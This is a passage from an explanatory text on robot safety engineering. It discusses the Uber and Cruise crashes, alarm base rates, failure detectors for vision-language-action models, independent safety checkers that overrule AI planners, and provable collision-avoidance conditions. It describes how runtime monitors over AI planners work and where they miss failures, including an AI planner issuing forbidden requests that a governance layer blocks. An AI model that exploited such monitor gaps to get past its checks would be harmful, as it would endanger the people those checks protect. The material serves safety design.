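The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which could have provided a second check, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. One reason, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, was that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

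### Why the car waited before braking

Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, held back the brakes for one second. During this "action suppression" it was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, unless the operator took over, but it did not alert her that the second had begun. The car travelled about 19 metres in that time. The software then sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, because the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision and the design did not permit hard braking just to make a collision less severe. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

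A calculation with made-up but reasonable numbers shows why false alarms are such a problem. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is hazardous, and a check catches 99 per cent of hazardous decisions but also flags 1 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 decisions, 100 are hazardous and the check catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are safe, and the check flags 999 of those. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real.

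In general, if *h* is the share of decisions that are hazardous, *c* the share of hazards the check catches, and *f* the share of safe decisions it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

This is Bayes' rule, which Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* to tell robot operators how far to trust an alarm. When hazards are rare, catching more of them hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. In the example, only 9.1 per cent of alarms would be real even if the check caught every hazard, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to about half.

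A robot can reduce false alarms by waiting one second and checking again before it acts. If the errors in the two checks were independent, about 91 per cent of alarms raised by both checks would be real, and the robot would still catch 98 per cent of hazards. But two checks made one second apart with the same sensors and software tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller. The wait also delays the response to every real emergency by one second.

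Braking at once can be right even when most alarms are false. With ten false alarms for each real one, it is right if failing to brake for a real hazard is more than ten times as bad as stopping needlessly. That is nearly always true for a slow service robot, which loses only a few seconds by stopping. But a needless emergency stop at 70 km/h can cause a crash. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the accident, although that count doesn't show how often needless braking was the cause. A compromise is to brake gently at the first alarm and harder once a second check confirms the hazard.

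Removing the delay alone would not have saved the woman. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed, so 1.2 seconds of braking would take only about 13 km/h off the car's speed. The system lost more time in the four seconds before the alarm, when it kept changing its classification of her. Uber's revised software keeps the tracking history and allows for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time.

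Uber also removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before the crash, so this is weak evidence about faster traffic. Still, it suggests that Uber could have relied less on the delay by fixing the perception errors that caused the false alarms.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs on real robots

Uber's engineers could at least look up how the software had classified the woman. A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It may not produce such a label, so researchers monitor its internal signals or the movements it plans.

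*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two such tests. The first measures how far the numbers in the network's last internal layer, *x*, lie from their average in the training data, μ. It uses the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ), where Σ describes how the numbers varied across the training data. A deviation counts for more in a direction where they hardly varied. The second test compares successive plans. These robots plan many movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. If the new plans keep contradicting the unused parts of the old ones, the robot is probably in trouble. Either test can raise the alarm, and neither has to learn from examples of failure.

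The researchers tried this with two models on six real-robot tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening drawers, with roughly 80 runs for each. They combined *precision* (the share of alarms that are real) and *recall* (the share of failures caught) across all possible alarm thresholds into one score, where 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 depending on the task and model, and the tests added only 1 to 2 per cent to the computing time.

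Combining tests did not always help. When one of the models stacked blocks, plan comparison alone scored 0.95, the unfamiliarity test 0.73, and the two combined 0.81. Seligmann and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar scene may not lead to failure. Their method can also miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because nothing in its signals or plans looks odd. They conclude that robots working around people can't rely on the method alone for safety.

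Failures are harder to detect on tasks the detector has never encountered. Podolinsky and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the internal signals that precede a failure. They recorded 399 runs of eight tabletop tasks on a real robot arm, of which 254 failed, and left out one task at a time to test the detector on new tasks. Their score is the share of failures detected before they happen, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. The detector scored 47.6 per cent on familiar tasks and 25.8 per cent on new ones. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20 per cent. SAFE, a method from 2025, scored 44.5 and 25.1 per cent in the same comparison, so Podolinsky and colleagues' detector was barely better on new tasks. The figures are noisy because each trial had only 12 to 14 successful runs for setting the alarm threshold.

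Results can depend heavily on who measures them. *ActProbe* (2026) introduces a detector that uses only the planned movements, and reports alarms before a failure becomes visible. When Podolinsky and colleagues reran it on new simulated tasks and counted only alarms that came before the failure, it scored between 14 and 30 per cent. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the timing requirement is fair. Early alarms mean little if they are inaccurate, because a detector that sounds at the start of every run is always early. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore ranks detection times only for methods that catch at least 40 per cent of failures and raise no alarm on at least 40 per cent of successful runs. One method narrowly missed the second requirement on real robots because it raised a false alarm on about 60 per cent of successful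 runs.

Engineers usually set the alarm threshold from successful runs, so that only a chosen share of those runs would trigger the alarm. This works as long as new runs resemble the old ones. In simulations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the usual methods kept to the chosen false-alarm limit on new tasks in at most 21 per cent of trials. Their method sets limits for false alarms and missed failures together, and it kept to the false-alarm limit in 40 to 86 per cent of the trials where it gave a threshold. It gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 trials, because the data could not support the limits. This is useful to a safety engineer, since an invalid threshold that looks valid gives false confidence.

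Here too, the share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate of failure. Depending on the limit chosen, Podolinsky and colleagues could guarantee that at least 58 to 71 per cent of alarms were real. But about 58 per cent of their simulated runs failed anyway, so under the lowest guarantee, a run with an alarm might be no more likely to fail than one picked at random. If only one run in 1,000 failed, as one would hope in a care home, even the highest guarantee would fall to about 0.2 per cent. The true share could be higher, but nobody can work it out from tests in which more than half the runs fail.

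"Failure" in these experiments also means failing at the task. More than half the failures on the real arm in that study were failed grasps, such as a gripper closing beside a mushroom instead of around it, which rarely hurts anyone. A robot that knocks a child's hand with its elbow while putting the mushroom on the plate would count as a success.

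## A separate checker that can overrule the planner

A robot can complete its task and still hurt someone while doing it, so designers can leave safety to a separate checker that has no part in the task. If the checker blocks an action the planner proposes, the robot takes a fallback action instead. For example, the laundry robot's planner might propose passing a person in the corridor at 0.6 metres per second. The checker could allow the command, reduce the speed to 0.2 metres per second, or block the command and make the robot wait.

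A separate checker lets engineers use a planner that they cannot verify. A large neural network may choose well nearly every time, but nobody can prove that it always will. If a few hundred lines of ordinary code can stop every dangerous command, only those lines need a proof. The checker has to be simple enough to verify, and it must not fail for the same reasons as the planner.

### Origins in railways and aircraft

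In 1985, Alcatel Austria began developing Elektra, a computer system that controls railway points and signals. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes its two channels, which have different designs. One works out the commands. The other, known as the "safety bag", tests each command against the railway's safety rules, such as a ban on setting conflicting routes for two trains. A command takes effect only if both channels agree.

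Railways suit this design unusually well. They had written safety rules long before they had computers, and track equipment detects which sections are occupied. If the channels disagree, the signals can stay red, which delays trains but rarely endangers them. Service robots usually have no comparable written rules, and standing still is not always safe for them.

In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed an architecture called Simplex so that they could change a machine's control software while the machine was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). The new software controls the machine, and an older, trusted controller takes over if the new software malfunctions.

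Lui Sha, one of its inventors, explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with an example about sorting lists. Engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They run the fast program inside a guard that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the guard checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does, because checking a sorted list is much easier than producing one.

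Robot commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command like "steer three degrees left" is correct. Simplex therefore checks the command's consequences. It accepts a command if the simple controller could still keep the machine stable afterward, and rejects any command that might lead to instability. This lets through many mediocre commands, which is fine because the checker is only there for safety. The check has to look ahead, because switching to the simple controller is useless once the machine is in a state that controller cannot handle.

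Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. The backup uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the backup can handle. In a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo stresses that having two different designs can make a system more or less reliable, and that the gain in reliability comes from a simple, dependable core.

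LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, France, brought a similar checker to robots. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes the version that Py and Ingrand published in 2004. This checker sits between the planning software and the software that runs the sensors and motors. It can block a request from the planner or interrupt an action already under way. It needs to interrupt actions because one that was harmless at the start can become dangerous. For example, a robot can safely unfold its arm while its base is still, but perhaps not if the base then starts to drive.

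### What the planner and checker share

In July 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler, who suffered a minor injury. Masson recounts that the child had fallen to the ground and the robot did not detect him. A separate checker that relied on the same detection software would not have helped, because it would have compared the robot's path with a list of obstacles that did not include the child, and approved the path.

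A checker can share several things with the planner, and each creates its own way for both to fail together.

| Shared part | Failure that defeats both | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt on the lens hides a person | A second sensor of another type |
| Perception software | The software labels a person as a shadow | A checker that uses raw distance readings |
| Computer | An overloaded planner delays the checker | A separate processor |
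| Link to the motors | The stop command never arrives | A separate circuit that cuts the drive |

Sha lists three properties engineers need to verify in such a system. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the designers have assumed. Running the checker on the same computer as the planner puts the first two properties at risk, even if the checker's code is perfect.

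Masson points out that an independent monitor can detect fewer problems and respond in fewer ways than monitors built into the main control software, but it still works when everything else has failed. One robot tour guide ran for five months with an independent monitor on separate hardware. Faults in the main software could not affect this monitor, but it had few ways to observe the robot or intervene. The monitor that Woodman and colleagues described in 2012 is far less independent. It can filter motor commands and stop the robot when the observations are very uncertain, but it relies on the controller's information about the world and so may share its errors.

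Simplicity and independence also conflict. A checker with its own camera needs its own software to recognise people, and that software is probably a neural network nobody can verify. A laser scanner is much simpler. It can detect something 40 centimetres ahead, but it can't distinguish a child from a curtain. The designer then has to treat every curtain as a child and accept the false stops. That is often the better choice for a slow robot, but it doesn't work for a robot that has to get close to things.

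### Turning a hazard into a monitor

LAAS later developed SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, to derive a monitor's rules from a list of hazards. Masson applied it to a robot that the French company Sterela was building to measure the brightness of runway lights. The robot works at night and carries its light sensor on an arm that passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps. The operator waits at the end of the runway and cannot see the robot.

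A hazard and operability study of the robot's missions covered 1,623 possible deviations and identified ten serious hazards. Six had to be addressed through operating rules or the mechanical design. For example, the control tower must confirm which runway the robot will check. The monitor could address the other four: excessive speed, entry into a prohibited zone, collision, and being unable to clear the runway for an emergency landing.

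For each hazard, SMOF divides the robot's possible states into three groups. If *v* is the robot's speed, *v*max the limit and *m* a margin, the groups for excessive speed are:

- safe: *v* < *v*max − *m*
- warning: *v*max − *m* ≤ *v* < *v*max
- catastrophic: *v* ≥ *v*max

The monitor intervenes in the warning states. The size of the margin depends on how quickly the situation can worsen while the monitor and brakes respond. The arm passes over the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. Suppose this is the speed limit, the arm can speed up by 1 metre per second every second, and detection and braking together take 0.2 seconds. The arm could gain 0.2 metres per second before the brakes take effect, so the monitor has to brake at 1.2 metres per second or below.

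SMOF describes each intervention by its effect and the conditions under which it works. Braking prevents the speed from rising, but only if the monitor brakes as soon as the robot enters the margin. If it brakes later, the speed may already be too close to the limit for braking to keep the robot from exceeding it.

Some hazards have no margin, meaning no intermediate state that could serve as a warning. A seat belt switch, for example, is either open or closed. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* explains when a margin exists and proposes an alternative for when it does not, using a robotic walking frame as its example.

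A computer program then searches for combinations of interventions and warning states that satisfy two properties. It uses a *model checker*, which explores every state that a model of the robot can reach. Masson writes the properties in a logic where A means "on every path", E "on some path", G "at every step" and F "at some step":

- Safety: AG ¬*catastrophic*. The robot never reaches a catastrophic state.
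- Permissiveness: AG(EF *s*), for every non-catastrophic state *s*. Wherever the robot has got to, it can still reach *s*.

Without the second property, a monitor that never released the brakes would count as a solution.

The program found no solution that satisfied both properties for the prohibited zones, because the only intervention available, a full stop, leaves the robot standing in the margin with no way of leaving it. Masson had to use a weaker property, EF *s*, which requires only that the robot can reach each state from its starting point. After such a stop, somebody has to walk out to the robot and move it before it can work again.

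Collisions were harder to prevent because the robot has to work inside the margin. Its arm cannot measure a lamp without getting close enough to hit it, so a monitor that stopped the robot whenever anything came near would prevent it from doing its job. The solution needed an additional laser scanner on the arm to distinguish low objects, such as lamps, from people and vehicles. The monitor stops the robot for tall objects, but for low ones it uses a new intervention that only prevents the robot from steering further towards them. This assumes that low objects do not move. A person lying on the runway could violate that assumption, much as the toddler at the shopping centre was lower than the robot's designers presumably expected.

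The first model placed a single obstacle at one point and had 16 warning states. A more realistic model, with several obstacles of different sizes, had 94 warning states, and the program could not find a solution for it. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, basing them on the simpler model, and the model checker confirmed both properties. So even a monitor with two interventions can be too complex to design automatically, though a model checker can still verify it.

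The rules for different hazards can also contradict each other. A car might have one rule to brake when it gets too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind gets too close. In dense traffic, both rules may apply at once. SMOF therefore combines the separate models at the end and checks them for conflicts.

### Safe-ROS: a proof and its limits

SMOF proves properties of a model of the robot. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) gets closer to the running software by checking the monitor's own program. Its example robot, which inspects a nuclear waste store, is an AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheel-drive vehicle with a laser scanner. The robot uses ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used set of tools for connecting the programs in a robot's software.

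Safe-ROS has three main parts. Standard ROS navigation software estimates the robot's position on a map, plans a path and issues speed commands. A separate safety agent monitors the laser readings. An interceptor, a short program between the navigation software and the motors, normally passes on the speed commands but replaces them with zero when the safety agent sends a stop signal.

The safety agent's only rule is to stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues wrote it in Gwendolen, a language for programs that act on explicit beliefs. When the smallest laser reading falls below that distance, the agent acquires the belief "too close". It then sends the stop signal and adds the belief "stopped".

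They used a model checker on the agent's program to show that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. They also wrote a second version of the interceptor's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. Dafny proved that this version outputs zero speed after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

These proofs are correct, but they guarantee less than they seem to. "Eventually" sets no time limit, because the model checker cannot handle explicit timing. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a delay that long would use up the whole margin before the brakes engage. The agent's rule also sends the signal and then adds the belief that it has stopped, so the property would still hold if the signal got lost and the robot kept driving.

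The test environment printed in the paper generates the belief "stopped" at random but never generates "too close". Unless "too close" enters the check in some other way, the agent never holds that belief, and the property is true only because nothing triggers it. Engineers can guard against such empty proofs by also checking that the trigger can occur.

There are also gaps between the requirement, the program and the proof. The requirement refers to 5 centimetres from the robot, but a laser scanner measures distance from itself, so the rule is right only if some part of the software allows for the robot's body. The Dafny proof covers a model of the interceptor, not the Python program that runs on the robot. In the model, a stop lasts until another message cancels it, whereas Benjumea and colleagues describe an interceptor that lets the robot resume driving when no new stop signals arrive.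 That design can't distinguish a broken connection from an all-clear. Requiring the checker to keep sending permission is safer, because the robot then stops when the messages stop.

The team tested the system on a mission with three inspection points, first in simulation and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the simulation, the safety agent stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep it further from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. They don't report how many trials they ran, so the results show that the system works but not how reliably.

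The safety agent in Safe-ROS is not yet as independent as its designers want, because it shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software. A scanner fault could blind both. They do run different programs in different languages, which protects against some software errors. Benjumea and colleagues intend to give the two parts separate hardware eventually, and they acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the present agent does. Building a safety agent makes more sense for their planned next step, in which it would guide the robot back to a door.

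### Supervising an action from start to finish

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader checker, called a runtime governance layer, for robots whose planner is an AI model. The planner cannot move the robot directly and must request a listed skill, such as grasping an object. Each skill comes with a description of its preconditions, its risk, the permissions it needs, and whether the robot can undo it.

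The layer first checks whether the robot may use the skill in its current setting. It then checks the details of the request, such as speed and force, and can allow, change or refuse the request, or refer it to a person. For example, it may permit a grasp near people only at lower speed and force. A watcher then monitors the action for violations, and a recovery manager decides whether to retry, undo the action, stop or hand over to a person. The layer also logs every decision.

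The researchers compared this with five alternatives, testing each method in 1,000 simulated trials of a robot arm on a mobile base. In half the trials, the planner requested something it was not allowed to do. In the rest, something went wrong during an action, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

| Method | Forbidden requests blocked | Violations detected during the action | Violations after which the robot carried on unsafely | Successful recoveries |
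|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Two stronger filters before the action | 96.2% each | 0% | 100% | 32.0% and 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

Even a filter that blocks 96 per cent of forbidden requests cannot detect what goes wrong during an action, because it stops checking once the action begins. Without the watcher, the layer detected no violations during actions, and removing only the recovery manager reduced successful recoveries from 93.0 to 31.1 per cent.

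The 61.3 per cent detection rate largely reflects probabilities that Qin and colleagues chose, so it does not measure how well the watcher recognises danger. They fixed the watcher's probability of noticing a violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in four different settings, an average of 0.6. When they set the probability to 1 in every setting, the watcher detected 96.4 per cent of violations. The study does not test what rate a watcher could achieve with real sensors.

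The most worrying result is that the watcher detected only 24.8 per cent of cases where a person came too close, because it responded to people only in the setting designed for shared spaces. Qin and colleagues describe this as a matter of calibration. But a person can walk into a room that the robot's settings class as empty, and detection matters most then. A service robot should monitor for people everywhere, even if it also uses stricter limits where it expects them.

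The layer blocked no permitted requests in simulation, but the researchers attribute this to the simulation's sharp boundary between permitted and forbidden requests, and they expect false stops in practice. Speed should not be a problem, since the checks before an action took less than a millionth of a second in 99 per cent of cases. Sending messages between programs on a real robot would add perhaps 100 to 500 millionths of a second per call, still well below the time between most control commands.

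The approach also depends on the planner requesting separate skills. A vision-language-action model makes no such requests, so the first check has nothing to examine. For these models, Qin and colleagues suggest limits on the movements themselves, such as the hand's speed and the space it may enter.

### Stopping, slowing down and asking for help

A checker that blocks an action has to put something in its place. Stopping is the most common choice because it is simple and usually safe. A stopped robot cannot run into anyone, and designers can make stopping the default when the checker crashes, as Qin and colleagues do.

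But stopping can make an injury worse. Masson cites findings by Malm and colleagues (2010) that most accidents between people and robots involve a robot crushing a person against an object. If the robot shuts down at that moment, the person stays trapped. Benjumea and colleagues also warn about robots stopping near a hazard.

It also matters whether the robot stops by braking or by cutting the power. A wheeled robot on a level floor can safely do either. An arm holding a pan of hot soup may drop it if the gripper loses power, and an arm without brakes may fall under its own weight. Designers can prevent this with brakes that lock and grippers that stay closed when the power is off. But a robot that balances on two legs falls if it loses power, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. It has to sit or kneel first, which requires working motors, sensors and balance software,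 and a fault in one of these may be the reason it has to stop. If designers can't make those parts reliable enough, they have to keep the robot far enough from people that it can fall without hitting anyone.

Slowing down is less disruptive because the robot can continue its task, and it protects people in the same way as the chair's gentle start. It also suits uncertain situations. For example, a robot with a faulty distance sensor could slow down and keep further away from everything. But slowing down doesn't help a person whose fingers are in a closing hatch. Some designs combine slowing and stopping by trying a gentle stop first, then a hard stop if the robot is still in danger. Masson notes that in one such design, the gentle stop runs inside the main controller and is unavailable if the controller has failed. The hard stop therefore has to work without the controller.

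Asking a person brings in knowledge that the robot lacks, but the person must be available, understand the situation and answer before the danger develops. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, the layer blocked every high-risk request that lacked human approval. When they removed the approval function, it blocked none. Random numbers stood in for people's decisions, so the experiment tested whether the layer blocks unapproved requests, not whether people approve the right ones. A person on standby may also not be paying attention, as in the Uber crash in Tempe.

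A robot that asks for help also needs a second fallback while it waits for an answer. The runway robot needs its radio link so that the operator always knows where it is, so Masson has the monitor stop the robot as soon as the link fails, without waiting for anyone to respond. Designers of a chair that carries a passenger might have it stop at the side of the corridor and call somebody else after a set time.

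### When the fallback causes the harm

Going to a safe place is the fallback that demands the most from the robot. Sterela's designers initially wanted the runway robot to drive off the runway if a plane had to make an emergency landing. Masson's analysis showed that they could trust the robot to do this only if they could certify everything involved, including the navigation, battery, sensors and motors. The battery alone ruled this out, because the robot could not measure its remaining charge precisely and might run out halfway. The revised design instead makes sure that the robot reports its position, so that the operator can fetch it.

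Preparing such journeys in advance can make them more trustworthy. Masson describes a helicopter system that chooses from a library of emergency flight paths computed before take-off. Engineers then have to certify only the part that follows the path, not the whole planner. The planned return to a door in Safe-ROS could work similarly, with stored waypoints that the navigation software cannot alter. A stored path can still be blocked, so the robot has to check it before setting off.

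A retreat can itself be dangerous, as an accident in San Francisco showed. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. In a recall notice for 950 cars that November, Cruise told NHTSA that the software had classed the collision as a side impact, so the taxi had pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

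Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor side impact, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. Here the car applied the rule after its software had misjudged the situation. The decision to pull over needed the same checks as any other decision. A validity check would have tested how certain the software was about the type of collision, and a precondition would have required the car to stay still unless it could establish that nobody was under or against it.

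Designers can analyze fallbacks the same way they analyze ordinary decisions. For the taxi, the options are to stay or pull over, and the relevant fact is whether someone is underneath. Staying when nobody is there blocks traffic and the car may be hit from behind, while pulling over when someone is there drags a person along the road. At city speeds and with the hazard lights on, staying by mistake is usually much less serious, so the car should require strong evidence that nobody is underneath before it moves.

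A good fallback needs less information and fewer working parts than the action it replaces. Staying put after a collision meets this test better than pulling over, and reporting a position meets it better than driving off a runway. Staying put is not always right, since a robot pressing someone against a wall has to release them. Designers therefore need to decide before the robot goes into service which fallback applies in each state, including when the robot has hit something and cannot tell what it was. A wheeled robot in that state should normally hold its position, stop pushing and call a person.

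## Physical safety conditions that can be proved

A checker that stops the robot has to act early enough for the stop to work. For collisions, engineers can calculate how early. They write the safety principle as a formula about distances, speeds and brakes, then prove that a robot that satisfies the formula never violates the principle.

No one can prove that a robot will never touch anyone, because a person can always walk into a stationary robot. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) therefore proves a weaker principle called *passive safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is standing still at the time.

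### How much room a robot needs

Suppose the laundry robot drives towards a person at speed *v*. Its checker runs every *e* seconds, where *e* must include any delay in the sensors, computer and brakes. The robot can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *b*, and the person moves at no more than *V*. In the worst case, the robot starts accelerating as hard as it can just after a check, and the person walks straight towards it.

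1. Until the next check, the robot travels *ve* + *Ae*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *Ae*.
2. It then brakes to a standstill, which takes (*v* + *Ae*)/*b* seconds and another (*v* + *Ae*)²/(2*b*) metres.
3. The person keeps walking the whole time and covers *V*(*e* + (*v* + *Ae*)/*b*).

Adding these distances and rearranging gives the condition in the proof:

distance > *v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Ae*²/2 + *e*(*v* + *V*))

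The first term is the robot's braking distance from its present speed, and the second is how far the person walks during that braking. The third term accounts for the delay between checks. Its last bracket is the distance the robot and the person cover before the next check, and the factor *A*/*b* + 1 is needed because the robot must also shed the speed it gains in that time.

In one example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at 1 m/s², and a person walks at up to 1.5 metres per second.

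| Distance covered (metres) | Check every 0.1 s | Check every 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, before it brakes | 0.105 | 1.500 |
| Robot, while it brakes | 0.303 | 1.000 |
| Person, throughout | 0.975 | 3.000 |
| Total | 1.383 | 5.500 |

The robot needs about 1.4 metres of clear space if it checks ten times a second, and 5.5 metres, more than many rooms have, if it checks once a second. Checking once a second also makes it hard to start moving, because a stationary robot then needs 3 metres of clear space before it may start, compared with 23 centimetres at ten checks a second.

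A slow checker therefore can't keep fast motion safe, however accurate it is. It can still approve a whole task, such as fetching the laundry, if a faster checker checks the movements. Designers can also restrict what the robot does between checks. If the robot holds its speed instead of accelerating, the distance needed at one check per second falls from 5.5 to 3.5 metres. A later version of the model in the paper does this by testing the acceleration the planner requests instead of the highest possible acceleration.

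Measurement errors increase the distance the robot needs. If its estimate of its position may be wrong by 0.2 metres, Mitsch and colleagues prove that adding 0.2 metres is enough, so the robot needs about 1.6 metres with the fast checker and 5.7 with the slow one. Weak brakes add more distance than this. On a floor where the brakes may have only half their normal force, the robot with the fast checker needs 2.5 metres instead of 1.4.

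### What the proof covers

The derivation above assumes that the robot drives in a straight line and brakes once. The proof also covers robots that follow curves and make any number of decisions. In the model, the robot may always brake or stay stopped, but it may accelerate or choose a new curve only if the distance condition holds. If the condition fails, the robot brakes along its previous curve, which the previous check already showed to be safe.

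The proof relies on an *invariant*, a statement that stays true however many times the robot repeats its loop of deciding and moving. Here the invariant is that whenever the robot is moving, its distance to every obstacle exceeds *v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b*, the room it would need if it braked immediately. Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to show that the invariant holds at the start, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it rules out a collision while the robot is moving. With twelve lines of hints from the researchers, KeYmaera X completed the proof of passive safety in 51,956 steps and about four and a half minutes.

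This work exposed a gap in the dynamic window algorithm, a widely used method from 1997. The algorithm lets a robot choose any speed from which it can brake before the nearest obstacle, but its definition of a safe speed ignores reaction time. In the example, the algorithm would keep the robot 25 centimetres from a stationary obstacle, but the robot needs 41 centimetres, even if it checks ten times a second.

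The proof is also cautious in ways that cause false stops. To simplify the arithmetic, it measures distance separately along the two axes of the map and requires one of the two to be large enough. For a person standing diagonally ahead, this can raise the required distance by 41 per cent, from 1.4 metres to almost 2. Tight spaces are a bigger problem because the robot has to slow down. For a robot that brakes and accelerates at 1 m/s², checks 20 times a second and has 25 centimetres of clearance in a doorway, Mitsch and colleagues calculate a speed of 0.61 metres per second if nothing else moves, but only about 0.12 if something may approach at 1 metre per second.

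Passive safety permits some behaviour that most people would call dangerous. A robot that stops suddenly in front of someone hurrying along a corridor satisfies it, because the robot is stationary when they collide. A stricter principle, *passive friendly safety*, requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. If people take half a second to react and then slow down at 2 m/s², the distance needed in the example increases by 1.3 metres, to 2.7 metres. The stricter principle seems better for a robot that shares corridors with frail people, though the robot will often have to wait.

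As with SMOF, a robot that never moves would meet the safety conditions, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robot can make progress, for example by crossing an intersection without hitting another vehicle. That proof assumes the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. Progress can't be guaranteed if somebody stands in the only doorway indefinitely.

### Turning a proof into a monitor

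All these results apply to a model, but a real robot may have worn brakes or meet someone who is running. The *ModelPlex* method detects such differences from the model while the robot operates. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain it with a water tank that must not overflow. The method's monitor checks each decision to let water in, because an alarm at the overflow would come too late. If the tank has room for 5 more litres and the next check may be 10 seconds away, the controller may let in at most half a litre per second.

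The monitor compares two successive sets of measurements from the robot and checks whether the model allows the robot to get from the first to the second. Checking this directly would mean solving the equations of motion and trying every possible choice while the robot drives. With ModelPlex, a theorem prover does that work in advance, reduces the check to a list of inequalities, and proves that they are the right ones. The robot's computer then only has to insert its measurements into the inequalities.

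Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors in this way:

- The controller monitor tests each command before it reaches the motors. If the proof doesn't cover the command, the robot carries out a fallback action that the proof does cover, such as braking.
- The model monitor tests whether the robot and its surroundings have just moved as the model allows. It would detect a robot that slows down less than its brakes should make it.
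- The prediction monitor tests whether a command would still be safe if the motion differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

The 2017 paper gives a controller monitor for passive safety. It checks that no obstacle moves faster than *V*, and that the robot is braking fully, standing still, or accelerating fully with enough distance. As printed, the monitor would reject a robot that coasts gently, because its simple model allows only those three options. A monitor built from the later version of the model, which permits any acceleration within the robot's limits, would avoid these false stops.

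A monitor may detect a departure from the model too late for the robot to avoid a collision. Suppose the robot in the example is 1.4 metres from a child who starts running towards it at 3 metres per second, twice the assumed maximum. The monitor detects this, and the robot brakes at once. It needs half a second and 25 centimetres to stop, but the child would cover 1.5 metres in that time, so they collide while the robot is still moving at about a quarter of a metre per second. Braking makes the collision milder, but it still violates the principle. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if reality stays within a known distance of the model. Designers who want to cover running children have to set *V* to a child's running speed and accept the longer distances.

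Another gap, which Safe-ROS also had, is between the monitor's formulas and the program that runs on the robot. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page on work by Rose Bohrer, Mitsch, Platzer and others, describes how the group extended its proofs to executable programs and applied them to ground robots that follow waypoints. The work includes proofs about interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of exact numbers, and a proof checker that the group also verified.

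### Control barrier functions

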